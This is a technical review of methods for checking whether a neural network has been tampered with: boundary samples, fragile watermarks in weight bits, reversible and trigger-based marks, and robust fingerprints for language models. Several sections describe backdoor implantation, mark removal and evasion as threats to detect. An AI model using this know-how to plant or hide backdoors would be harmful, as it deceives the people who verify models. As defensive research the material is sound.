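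Bai and colleagues question whether anyone needs to generate samples without seeing the weights, since the owner can make them and give them to a trusted third party to distribute. A reseller who makes samples from an unverified model may record the answers of an altered one, and every later check would then confirm the wrong model. That seems a good reason to leave generation to the owner whenever the owner is willing.

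### A pair on either side of the boundary

Gao and colleagues build pairs of images that straddle a boundary. They first add a small layer that reduces the network's $N$ classes to two, with weights derived from a secret key that differs for each user. Starting from random pixels, they search for an image on which the two new scores are nearly equal and large. They move the image across the boundary in steps as small as a millionth of the pixel range, and keep the images from just before and just after the label flips.

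The extra layer takes all $N$ of the network's scores as input, so the host must either return those scores or run the layer itself, which is more than a label-only service provides.

In one experiment, the researchers implanted a backdoor using ten marked images. A single pair detected it in 99.6% of tests on CIFAR-10, 92.6% on traffic signs and 99.2% on flowers. Two unrelated samples from a method by Yin and colleagues (2023), which only approaches the boundary, detected the same backdoors in 86.1%, 73.7% and 47.6% of tests. Edge-points gave similar results to Yin's samples.

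The fine-tuning tests on traffic signs closely match the 50% limit. As the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rose from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$, a single one of Yin's samples detected the change in 47% to 48% of tests. Two unrelated samples did so in 72% to 76%, close to the 75% expected if each had an independent 50% chance of detecting it. The straddling pairs improved from 51.4% at the smallest learning rate to 100% at the largest. A pair can miss a small change because a boundary that moves by less than the gap between the two images can stay between them.

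At a learning rate of $10^{-9}$, pairs still detected 77.6% of changes on CIFAR-10, while ordinary images detected none. These results are hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because harmless rounding differences between two graphics cards might also flip an image this close to the boundary. Pairs detected 8-bit quantization in only 44.7% of tests on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.0% for two unrelated edge-points. Gao and colleagues suggest that unrelated samples gain from being independent, while the two members of a pair are nearly the same image. That explains why the second image added only about three percentage points, but not why pairs that usually detected very slight fine-tuning missed quantization more than half the time.

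### Ties between many classes

Bai and colleagues took the other route past 50% in their 2024 method, which places samples where $K$ classes meet. They choose a set $C_{\text{sub}}$ of $K$ classes, by default the ones the network already considers most likely for the starting image. They then adjust the image, within a limit on the distortion, to maximize the partial entropy

$$H=-\sum_{i\in C_{\text{sub}}}p_i\log p_i$$

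For three or more classes, $H$ is largest when they share the probability equally and the other classes have none. For two classes, it is largest when each has a probability of about 0.37, which leaves 0.26 for the others. The search requires white-box access to the reference model, but the check requires only top labels. The search needs no second derivatives, so it is much faster than the search for sensitive samples. On the vision model for which a sensitive sample took 193 seconds to generate, one of these samples took 8.4 seconds and a PublicCheck sample took 18 seconds.

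Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity grows with $K$. They define sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy, a measure that compares two probability distributions, between the predictions $p$ before tampering and $p+\Delta p$ after it:

$$-\sum_i\bigl(p_i+\mathbb E[\Delta p_i]\bigr)\log p_i$$

If tampering is equally likely to move the local boundary in any direction, each $\mathbb E[\Delta p_i]$ is zero. The only remaining term is the entropy of $p$, which equals $\log K$ when $p$ is split evenly among $K$ classes, and so rises with $K$.

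The definition is weak because the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself is its entropy, not zero, so the formula gives $\log K$ even for an unchanged model. The proof shows that a prediction evenly tied between more classes is more uncertain, but not that its label flips more often. The count that gave $1-1/K$ is a better reason to expect more frequent flips, although it also assumes symmetrical changes.

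The experiments support the conclusion. In what they call a "targeted attack", Bai and colleagues gave one training image the nearest wrong label and fine-tuned only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, a single query detected this attack in 35.7% of tests with $K=2$ and 65.2% with $K=10$. Both figures are about 72% of the ideal rates, which are 50% and 90%. This would happen if the attack left the order of the tied classes unchanged in roughly a quarter of tests and shuffled it at random in the rest, but two figures are too few to establish this. At $K=10$, the method's detection rate for targeted attacks was more than double PublicCheck's on CIFAR-10 and 47% higher on ImageNet.

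### Steeper boundaries and rehearsed attacks

Narrowing the margin reduces only the numerator of $d$. In *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues (2025) also increase the denominator by searching for steep parts of the boundary, where the scores respond strongly to the weights. Computing the gradient norm directly would again require slow second derivatives, so they use the size of the logits as a stand-in. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the search can raise the tied logits together without breaking the tie. Gao and colleagues had used large scores for the same purpose, reasoning that strong activations in one layer go with large gradients for the weights that follow it. Bai and colleagues also spread their samples over different parts of the boundary, so that a change that misses one sample has a better chance of affecting another.

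He, Bai and colleagues (2024) instead simulate tampering by using an ensemble of models close to the reference model and looking for inputs on which the models' outputs diverge. (This He is not the one who developed the sensitive-sample method.) Their method uses a sample of actual changes rather than assuming that all directions of change are equally likely, so the results may depend on which changes the sample includes. Their code, CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, covers a wider range of tampering than the early experiments did, including unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen training data, and online learning, which continues training on new data.

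In *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues compare these methods on ImageNet using a single query. The table gives detection rates as percentages. "Ensemble" is the method of He, Bai and colleagues, and "tie" and "steep" are the 2024 and 2025 methods of Bai and colleagues.

| Change | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | Ensemble | Tie, K=2 | Tie, K=10 | Steep, K=2 | Steep, K=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
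| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 35.4 | 42.5 | 84.9 | 56.3 | 88.7 | 62.1 | 91.4 |
| Unlearning | 43.1 | 59.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 93.9 |
| Online learning | 56.8 | 55.9 | 88.3 | 66.1 | 90.5 | 73.9 | 93.5 |
| Backdoor | 67.1 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 84.9 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Pruning | 72.2 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Quantization | 81.2 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
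| Different architecture | 82.6 | 84.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 96.1 |
| Flipped bits | 91.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from tying more classes. For fine-tuning of the last layer, going from 2 to 10 classes adds 32 percentage points to the 2024 method, while choosing a steep boundary adds 6 points at $K=2$ and 3 at $K=10$. The ensemble method comes within four points of the 2024 method at $K=10$ in every row.

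The 50% limit applies to small, symmetrical changes at an exact tie between two classes. All the two-class rates are above 50%, which is possible because larger changes can make the model predict one of the other 998 ImageNet classes.

### Which changes remain hard to detect?

Fine-tuning the last layer at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ has the lowest detection rate in every column. Sensitive samples detect it least often of all the methods, even though He and colleagues designed them around the last layer's weights. The small size of the change therefore seems to matter more here than which layer it affects.

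The 2024 method did worse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, missing about a third of targeted attacks on a single query with ten-way ties. The other difficult case in that paper was an attack that mislabelled one training image and fine-tuned all the layers. Both attacks barely move most of the boundary.

Even perfectly placed samples would miss some changes, because two unrelated networks will sometimes choose the same class by chance. In the ImageNet comparison, a network with a different architecture gave the reference label on 3.9% of the best samples. A single matching label is therefore never strong evidence that the model is unchanged.

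Sending a few extra queries is an easy way to catch more attacks. If samples failed independently, five queries that each detect 35.7% of attacks would together miss about 11%, while five that each detect 65.2% would miss about 0.5%. In the 2024 experiments, five samples with ten-way ties detected every type of tampering in every test, on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. With only ten tampered models of each type, those tests covered few distinct attacks, and a subtler one could go undetected.

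### Networks trained to resist small image changes

Some owners use adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered images so that small pixel changes don't flip its label. This smooths the boundary, so it might leave few steep places for a sample. Bai and colleagues tested their steep-boundary method on two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, with 92.4% and 93.3% accuracy on ordinary images. They fine-tuned the last layer at the same low learning rate as in the ImageNet tests and used one query per check. The search took slightly longer, and detection fell slightly for two-class samples, but the method remained effective for samples with more classes.

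They suggest that adversarial training smooths the boundary between an image's true class and the wrong class an attacker wants, but does not explicitly smooth the places where three or more classes meet. This is plausible, but they call it an intuitive explanation and leave the details to future work. Another possible reason is that samples with more tied classes have more ways to flip, so they can lose some sensitivity without failing. Adversarial training also limits how fast the scores change with the pixels, whereas $d$ depends on how fast they change with the weights. A network can be smooth in its pixels and still respond sharply to a change in its weights, in which case the owner's main extra work is a longer search for the boundary.

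## How does a fragile watermark work, and what does it add to a file hash?

Unlike sensitive samples and boundary inputs, a fragile watermark requires the owner to change the reference model, either by altering the stored weights directly or by altering the network's trained behaviour.

### A tag in the lowest bits

A basic mark in the weights is easy to make. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale) and 23 for the fraction (the digits). Flipping the last fraction bit changes a weight by at most one part in eight million. The owner also needs a secret key and a function that computes a short tag from the key and the model, so that nobody without the key can predict the tag. Marking the model then takes three steps:

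1. Choose $t$ weights and set the last bit of each to zero.
2. Compute a $t$-bit tag of the whole model in this state.
3. Write the tag into the cleared bits.

A checker who holds the key reads the stored tag, clears those bits again, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If an attacker has altered only the stored tag, the comparison fails. If the attacker has altered anything else, the model has a new tag that the attacker can't predict, and it matches the stored one with probability

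$$2^{-t}$$

An 8-bit tag misses one edit in 256, and a 32-bit tag misses one in about 4.3 billion. A 256-bit tag makes an accidental match practically impossible and takes up the last bit of only 256 weights. These rates are the same for a single flipped bit as for a full retraining, whereas the detection rates for sensitive samples depend on the kind of edit.

Two simpler marks show why the tag has to depend on both the key and the weights. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes both. In the first, the owner sets the last bit of every weight to 1. An attacker can edit the model and then set those bits to 1 again. In the second, the owner stores a copy of the first 16 bits of each weight in the last 16. An attacker can change both halves in the same way, and after accidental damage the checker can't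 tell which half is wrong.

### A mark that comes out again

Even a small tag changes the owner's weights. In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) consider this unacceptable for an integrity check, especially in medical, military or legal uses. Their watermark is reversible, so a checker can remove it and recover the original weights exactly.

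They first look for weights where small changes do little harm. In a convolutional layer, each channel is a group of weights that produces one output map. They run validation images through the network and choose the channels whose average output carries the least information. They then take two neighbouring digits from each weight in those channels, starting at the second significant digit in their experiments. They give this two-digit number the weight's sign and add 128, which produces a whole number between 29 and 227.

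The owner then finds the most common of these numbers, $P$, and an unused number, $Z$, above it. Adding 1 to every number between them leaves $P+1$ free. Each weight at $P$ can now carry one bit by staying at $P$ for a 0 or moving to $P+1$ for a 1. Suppose $P$ is 130, the numbers are 130, 130, 131, 129, 130, and the message is 1, 0, 1. The marked numbers are 131, 130, 132, 129, 131. A checker reads each 131 as a 1 and each 130 as a 0, then subtracts 1 from every number above 130 up to $Z$, which restores the original numbers.

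The message is the SHA-256 digest of the original model. The checker extracts it, restores the weights, hashes them and compares the two digests. In the experiments, the method restored all five test networks without error. Marking one layer of ResNet152 changed its accuracy on ImageNet from 85.9% to between 85.7% and 86.0%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. The largest loss, from 76.8% to 76.2%, came from marking three layers of MobileNet and slightly exceeds the 0.5-point limit in the paper's abstract. But that mark was 70,416 bits long, and a digest needs only 256 bits plus some settings, so it should reduce accuracy less.

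Guan and colleagues also report that their check detected every modification or erasure they tried on ResNet152, although they don't give the number or size of these edits. They base their security argument on the difficulty of finding two models with the same digest, but that covers only an attacker who leaves the mark alone. Someone who can read the mark can remove it, edit the restored weights and embed a new digest. To prevent this, the scheme relies on encrypting the settings that show where the mark is. But in their own example, Alice posts a model for anyone to download and Bob checks his copy. If every user needs the key, an attacker can get it too. Alice could solve this by embedding a digital signature, which she makes with a private key and anyone can verify with a public one.

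### Marks behind a secret transform

Two other schemes from 2021 hide the mark in weighted sums of many weights rather than in individual digits. One of them, NeuNAC, by Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, divides the weights into blocks and applies a secret linear transform to each. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies its best candidates, adjusts the weights' lowest bits until each transformed block carries the right mark. If a later check finds a wrong mark in a block, the checker knows to examine that block.

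Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, say that NeuNAC doesn't reduce performance, while Gao and colleagues say that it does and that it misses some edits. Any scheme that gives each block a short mark would be likely to miss some edits. With 8 bits per block, an edit to one block would go undetected once in 256 times, and an edit to ten blocks would go undetected with probability $2^{-80}$. Retraining changes nearly every block, so it would still almost certainly be detected.

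*DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) embeds a watermark using a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns in a list of numbers from fine detail. The transform turns a layer's weights into 32 bands of coefficients. The method leaves the 16 coarser bands unchanged and writes two bits into each coefficient selected from the finer bands, at positions determined by a secret list of 256 random values. Each layer holds about one kilobyte of watermark data. ResNet18's accuracy stayed at 99.00% on handwritten digits, 88.40% on CIFAR-10 and 67.71% on ImageNet. With three bits per coefficient, it fell by 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points.

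The researchers then tampered with marked networks by retraining them with a backdoor, swapping one output class for another, or fine-tuning them at ten times the original learning rate. The check detected all three changes. After the backdoor training and the fine-tuning, between 46% and 71% of the hidden bits were wrong, roughly as expected if the tampering had scrambled them.

The hidden message contains a description of the model and a hash of that description, but no hash of the weights. The checker confirms that the message has survived and infers that the weights are unchanged. This is a reasonable test for retraining, which changes almost every weight, but an attacker who changed only the 16 coarser bands could in principle leave the message intact.

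### Check bits in every weight

Gao and colleagues use far more of the available space, so that a checker can find a single damaged weight and often repair it. They shuffle a layer's weights with a secret key and arrange them in a ring. In each 32-bit weight, they protect the first 11 bits, which hold the sign, the exponent and the first two fraction bits. They reserve the next bit for a later adjustment and use the remaining 20 for checks. The last nine of these check the rest of the same weight. The other 11 combine the weight's protected bits with the previous weight's protected bits and the key, using XOR, an operation that can be undone by applying it again.

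If one weight is damaged, the checker can therefore recover its protected bits from the next weight in the ring, unless that weight is damaged too. If a share $q$ of the weights is damaged at random, about $q^2$ of all weights can't be repaired, which is 4% at $q=20\%$ and 25% at $q=50\%$. This is consistent with the experiments, where recovery worked well on the three larger networks up to around 20% damage. The researchers replaced random weights only in the first layer, which holds well under 1% of the weights in networks of this kind. Retraining would leave almost no intact neighbours to recover bits from. The method may therefore help with faulty memory or a local edit, but it can't undo a backdoor that an attacker added by retraining.

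Gao and colleagues estimate that an edit has about a one-in-a-million chance ($2^{-20}$, for 20 check bits) of passing both checks. Their simplest version doesn't justify this estimate. It fills the last nine bits with the remainder from dividing the previous 23, read as a number, by 512. That remainder is just the last nine of those 23 bits, so it stays the same if an attacker changes only the sign or the exponent. The estimate needs a proper hash function, which they mention as an alternative.

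Overwriting so many bits can also damage the network. These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Gao and colleagues measured before and after marking, and after they used the reserved bit to compensate:

| Network | Original | With check bits | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 97.65 | 97.54 | 97.82 |
| AlexNet | 97.49 | 97.63 | 98.63 |
| ResNet18 | 71.89 | 64.16 | 72.06 |
| ResNet50 | 73.93 | 58.27 | 74.01 |

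They suggest that small errors grow from layer to layer, which would explain why the deepest network lost the most accuracy. To compensate, they set the reserved bit to whichever value moves the weight in the direction that lowers the training error. They keep an adjustment only if it raises accuracy on the test images, so the last column probably overstates accuracy somewhat.

Even if a marked model truly regains its accuracy, many of its individual answers may differ from the original model's, as they do after quantization. The owner therefore has to add the mark before evaluating and approving the model. Guan and colleagues' method avoids this if users remove the mark before running the model.

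### Would a hash kept elsewhere do the same job?

An owner can store a digest for each block of a model's weights and keep a backup copy, then use the digests to find a damaged block and the backup to restore it exactly. Gao and colleagues' argument that a hash can't locate or repair damage applies to a single digest for the whole model. For a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, digests for blocks of 16,384 weights would take up about 14 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the model, and storing them wouldn't change any weights. A 2021 scheme called RADAR also keeps its check bits in separate memory, and sets the weights in a corrupted block to zero to limit the harm.

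The remaining advantage of a watermark is that it is stored in the weights, so it stays with the model. Abuadbba and colleagues point out that a separate signature can be lost or deleted by an attacker, and that each new model needs its own, which is a burden on devices without secure storage. These are real inconveniences, but a checker can treat a missing signature as a failed check.

The watermark's key must also be kept safe. It has to stay secret from anyone who might alter the model, whereas a digest can be public as long as nobody can replace it. The advantage is that one key can cover many models. If a device checks its own weights, the owner must store the key where an attacker who can rewrite the weights can't read it.

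A digital signature in the file's header may combine the advantages of a file hash and a fragile watermark. It is stored with the model, the checker needs no secret to verify it, and it doesn't change the weights. The main risk is that software drops the header when it converts the file to another format. A mark in the weights would survive conversion if the values stayed exactly the same, but rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits would erase a mark in their lowest bits.

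In their 2024 survey, Gao and colleagues also note that editing a comment in a model file shouldn't count as tampering. The owner can allow such edits by hashing the weight values instead of the whole file. The standards body MPAI still lists detecting or locating modifications with a fragile watermark as a use case. For most owners who can read the weights, a signed hash seems the better choice.

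### Marks in trained behaviour

A remote customer needs a watermark that can be checked by querying the network. The owner can train the network to give a chosen response to certain trigger inputs, much as an attacker plants a backdoor. But backdoors can survive further training, so the owner has to make this one easy to break.

*Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (2021) presents a method that alternates between two stages of training to embed trigger images near the decision boundary, so later fine-tuning tends to change how the network classifies them. Yin and colleagues report that embedding the mark lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 90.3%. In *DeepAuth*, a 2022 framework, the owner fine-tunes the boundary differently for each copy, so the mark can also show which user received that copy.

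Yin and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged. They train a second network, a generator, to turn random numbers into images. Its loss function is

$$L=L_{\text{cla}}+a\,\mathrm{Var}(P)$$

The first term rewards images whose classifier labels match a secret list. The second penalizes differences between the class probabilities $P$, which pushes the images towards a tie between several classes. On one image from a generator trained with both terms, five classes had probabilities of about 15% and a sixth had 25%. On an image from a generator trained with only the first term, one class had 99.8%.

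The check's ability to detect changes depended heavily on the weight $a$. The researchers made 100 trigger images and then fine-tuned only the classifier's last layer. With $a=1$, every trigger kept its label throughout the fine-tuning, so the check missed the change in all four networks. In ResNet18, an average of 56% kept their labels with $a=100$, and only 26% did with $a=800$. A single changed label counts as a detection, so both settings produced far more changed labels than the check needed. On a 100-class network with $a=4000$, as many as 97% of the triggers kept their labels at one stage, so only three revealed the change.

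Yin and colleagues call this a watermark, but it is a fragile fingerprint in the sense used here. They say that the owner only needs to query the classifier, although the loss depends on the classifier's probabilities, so the owner needs at least grey-box access. Ordinary training of the generator would also require gradients through the classifier, which normally means having its weights.

*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication* presents another method that uses specially made images. According to the 2024 survey, hashes of blocks of the weights are hidden in these images, and so are stored outside the network. The method locates tampering with an average accuracy above 99.42%. The survey also describes related samples that tolerate pruning and quantization but still reveal backdoors. Their designers keep the scores on each sample closer to those on a natural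 image, so that a small change is less likely to flip the label. Choosing how close is difficult because a harmless update may change the weights more than a malicious edit does.

### Networks that return images

Some networks turn one image into another, for example to remove noise, and so have no class labels to flip. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes training these networks to give a visible response to a trigger. In the main experiment, the network reproduces ordinary images but returns a solid green block when an image has a small purple square in the top left corner. The training loss adds the error on the green block to the error on ordinary images.

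They define a successful fragile watermark by three conditions:

- **Fidelity:** the mark doesn't significantly reduce the network's performance.
- **Retrievability:** the trigger reliably produces the mark before any tampering.
- **Fragility:** any alteration to the model corrupts or removes the mark.

They measure the last two with a correlation that is 1 for matching images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The mark counts as present if the correlation is above 0.95 and broken if it is below. All seven networks passed on three sets of images. Before tampering, the correlation was at least 0.998. After one or five epochs of fine-tuning, or after training in a different trigger, it was usually within 0.06 of zero. Nine wrong triggers, with the square in another place or another colour, gave a correlation of at most 0.061.

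The definition covers "any alteration", which would include pruning, quantization and changing a single weight, but the researchers only tested fine-tuning and overwriting the mark. Even one epoch of fine-tuning goes through the whole training set, which is a large intervention compared with the slight fine-tuning in some boundary experiments. The correlation also depends on the choice of response. When the response was a small coloured patch instead of a full block, the correlation after one epoch was still 0.87 for two networks, presumably because the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

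Their standard for fidelity is also loose. They accept any change in mean squared error below 0.02, but one network's total error on CIFAR-10 was only 0.0001, so it could have risen almost 200-fold and still met the standard. The measured changes were much smaller, although another network's error on ImageNet rose from 0.0007 to 0.0012.

These networks may not need a trained-in mark. Each output contains 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours), and fine-tuning would probably change many of them even on an ordinary photograph. An owner could record some outputs in advance and compare them later, as with a fingerprint, without teaching an approved model a hidden response. But a customer can recognise the green block without stored outputs, even if harmless differences between machines alter a few pixels.

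### Language models

The 2024 survey found that work on fragile watermarks had mostly dealt with image classifiers. Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no fragile watermark for a language model's weights or trained behaviour. The recent work they found concerns marks meant to survive changes. *OpenStamp* (2026), for instance, judges watermarks by how detectable they remain after fine-tuning and quantization, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a mark in the weights that is meant to resist both. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists fine-tuning and merging with other models among the stresses on trained-in marks.

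*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a fragile signal in the generated text and combines it with a robust one, so that a reader's software can classify a passage as intact, tampered with or unmarked. This shows whether someone has edited the text after the model wrote it, but not whether the model's weights have changed.

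Some marks meant to be robust turn out to be fragile. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that quantization, pruning or fine-tuning often reduces the effectiveness of memorized question-and-answer pairs to zero. These pairs would still make poor tamper detectors, because they may survive some changes to the model, and a different system prompt can disable them even when the weights are the same.

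A language model's size doesn't prevent its owner from marking its weights. The owner could store the 256-bit tag in 256 of the model's billions of weights, although the 20 check bits that Gao and colleagues use wouldn't fit in a 16-bit weight.

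## How do these marks differ from fingerprints built to survive fine-tuning?

Most recent work on identifying language models serves owners who suspect that someone has copied their model, modified it and put it online under another name. Such an owner asks whether the suspect model descends from theirs, and a match is the finding. An integrity check asks whether the deployed model is exactly the approved one, and a mismatch is the alarm. A robust fingerprint, which tests for descent, should therefore match in some cases where a fragile one should not:

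| What happened to the model | Fragile fingerprint or watermark | Robust fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Match | Match |
| Fine-tuning | Mismatch | Match |
| Quantization | Mismatch | Match |
| Swap for an unrelated model | Mismatch | Mismatch |

The names "fingerprint" and "watermark" don't reliably indicate a mark's purpose. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* points out that researchers have called the same mechanism, a trained-in response to a trigger, both a fingerprint and a backdoor watermark.

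### How the costs of errors swap

In an ownership dispute, a false match can lead an owner to accuse an innocent developer of piracy, and a false mismatch lets a copier escape. In an integrity check, a false match means a tampered or malicious model is accepted as legitimate, and a false mismatch raises a false alarm. *Graph Embedded Structure Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy* (2025) describes both uses for perceptual hashes, which, unlike SHA-256, give similar models similar digests. A perceptual hash that matches too readily may produce false matches in both uses.

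Integrity checks and ownership claims need different thresholds. Suppose a checker sends 100 test inputs to a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. One changed answer is enough to raise an integrity alarm, while an ownership claim might need only 50 matches if unrelated models never produce more than 10. Lowering the required number of matches catches more copied models but misses more tampering.

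### A chosen distance from the boundary

Both kinds of fingerprint can use inputs near a decision boundary. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, avoid the boundary itself because labels there don't survive modification. They also avoid inputs far from it, because unrelated classifiers would give those the same labels. To find an image in between, they start from one that the network puts in class $i$, choose another class $j$, and solve

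$$\min_x\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i-z_j+k)+\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\max_{t\ne i,j}z_t-z_i\Bigr)$$

The first term is zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second is zero once no other class scores higher than $i$. The parameter $k$ is therefore a minimum margin. An image with margin $k$ keeps its label under any weight change smaller than about $k/\|\nabla_W m\|$, by the earlier formula for the smallest change that can flip a label. This threshold should be as small as possible for a fragile fingerprint, but for IPGuard it should exceed the changes a copier is likely to make.

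Cao and colleagues made 100 such images for each of three classifiers and tested them on 39 copies that they had fine-tuned, retrained or pruned. The lowest match rate was 71%, for a heavily pruned copy of the CIFAR-10 network. Fifty networks with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network, trained from different random starting weights, matched on at most 9% of the images, so any threshold between 10% and 71% would have separated the copies from the unrelated networks.

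The same images would make a poor integrity check, because all 100 labels stayed the same in 30 of the 39 modified copies. On both CIFAR networks, the labels stayed the same even when Cao and colleagues reset the last layer to random values and retrained the whole network.

### Secret questions trained into a language model

An owner who plans to release a language model's weights can first teach it secret questions with unusual answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose answers that are uncommon but still plausible, so that learning them disturbs the model as little as possible:

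1. Use a language model to generate a natural-sounding English prompt of 16 tokens.
2. Run the original model on it and rank the possible next tokens by probability. Set aside the top tokens that together hold 80% of the probability.
3. Pick the secret answer at random from the next three tokens on the list.
4. Fine-tune the model on many such pairs, mixed with text that the original model generated. After every training step, move the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values.

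The original model gives these answers an average probability of 1.4%. Adding up to 24,576 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, did not significantly lower its benchmark scores.

Fine-tuning the marked model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, tested whether the marks persist. A pair survived if its secret answer was still the model's most likely output. Of 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, and of 8,192 pairs, more than 60% did. When the answers were random tokens, only 8.9% of 1,024 pairs survived. Training without the safeguards in step 4 raised survival from 77% to 97.1% but lowered the benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

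The share is smaller for the larger set, again because the margins are smaller. As the number of pairs grows, the marked model gives the secret answers a lower average probability, so more of the answers are close to being forgotten.

An owner doesn't need every pair to survive. If each answer is a random choice among $k$ tokens and more than $m$ of $M$ answers match, the chance that the model is unrelated is small. Nasery and colleagues bound the false positive rate by

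$$\exp\left(-\frac2M\left(m-\frac Mk\right)^2\right)$$

With 1,024 pairs and $k=3$, a 40% match gives a bound of about one in 9,000. At 77%, the bound is negligible. The bound holds only while the random choices remain secret.

### Prompts that survive without any training

It is too late to train a fingerprint into a model that is already public. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead search for prompts that can serve as a fingerprint without changing the model. They treat the model's first output token as a class label, so there is a decision boundary between every two tokens.

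Each prompt begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 adjustable tokens. The owner picks two words from one category, such as two animals, and looks for an ending that makes the model slightly prefer one of them. The search replaces tokens in the ending with whichever candidates most reduce a loss. If $m=z^+-z^-$ is the chosen word's lead over its rival, the loss is

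$$-\log\frac1{1+e^{-m}}+\alpha|m|+\beta\max\Bigl(0,\;\log\sum_{t\ne +,-}e^{z_t}-z^+\Bigr)$$

The first term rewards a lead for the chosen word, and the second penalizes a large lead. The third applies when all other tokens together outweigh the chosen word.

A larger $\alpha$ moves the prompt closer to the boundary. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, the first two terms are lowest at a lead of $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 2.2 for $\alpha=0.1$. At the default of 0.5, they are lowest at an exact tie, but the penalty is lopsided. Compared with a tie, a lead of 1 for the chosen word raises the loss by 0.12, while a lead of 1 for its rival raises it by 1.12. A search that stops early therefore tends to leave the chosen word a little ahead, which probably helps the preference survive small changes.

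When Hu and colleagues used IPGuard's loss in the same procedure, it identified none of the modified models. They attribute this to the lack of a robustness term, although IPGuard does limit each rival class's logit separately. That may not be enough with a large vocabulary. If 128,000 other tokens each have a logit 8 below the chosen word's, each is about 3,000 times less likely than that word, but together they are about 43 times more likely, so samples would rarely contain either word of the pair.

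To check a suspect model, the owner runs 300 prompts and records which word in each pair the model is more likely to output. The owner then compares the share of matches with a threshold set 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models. If the service returns probabilities, the owner needs only one query per prompt. If it returns only text, the owner samples each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries.

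Hu and colleagues tested five base models and about 700 public variants of them. With probabilities, they identified 90% to 97% of each model's further-trained variants and 88% to 96% of its quantized ones. With text alone, they identified 87% to 96% of the further-trained variants and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. At most 1.5% of unrelated models matched in any test.

These figures give the share of models that cleared the threshold, not how many preferences survived in each model. In the researchers' analysis of individual fingerprints, derived models differed from the original on an average of 40% of the bits, and unrelated models on 86%. Chance would make unrelated models differ on only half the bits, so the measure may count something besides reversed preferences. Still, it seems clear that the method tolerates many changed answers.

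### Newer fingerprints and their limits

Spreading a weak signal over many answers is another way to make a fingerprint robust. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* trains a model to favour a secret part of the vocabulary when it writes on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. The secret part changes with the preceding text. If it normally accounts for a share $\gamma$ of tokens, and $N$ of the $L$ tokens in the suspect's answers belong to it, the test statistic is

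$$\frac{N-\gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}$$

With $\gamma=0.25$ and 10,000 tokens, a share of 27% gives a z-score of 4.6. This is above a threshold of 4, which an unmarked model would exceed about three times in 100,000.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) found that this method had damaged the model's French writing more than the method's evaluation suggested. In a reproduction of one of its settings with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on French benchmarks fell only from 64% to 61%, but an AI judge's average score for French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

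Their remedy is to favour a secret token only when its logit is close to that of the model's first choice. A single answer is most fragile at these near-ties, but the check combines evidence from up to 1,000 responses, so a modification that reverses some of them at random weakens the excess of secret tokens without necessarily removing it. In tests that included 4-bit quantization, removing half the weights and further training on French conversations, the restriction gave a better trade-off between detection and writing quality than the older method.

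Other methods from 2026 also look for patterns that can't be found in any single answer. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reconstructs a hidden signature from many answers, even if some queries fail. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses secret patterns of meaning, which remained detectable in a new model trained on the marked model's outputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare how internal representations change from layer to layer, and store the result in less than 0.3 MiB. They report that this fingerprint survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging with other models.

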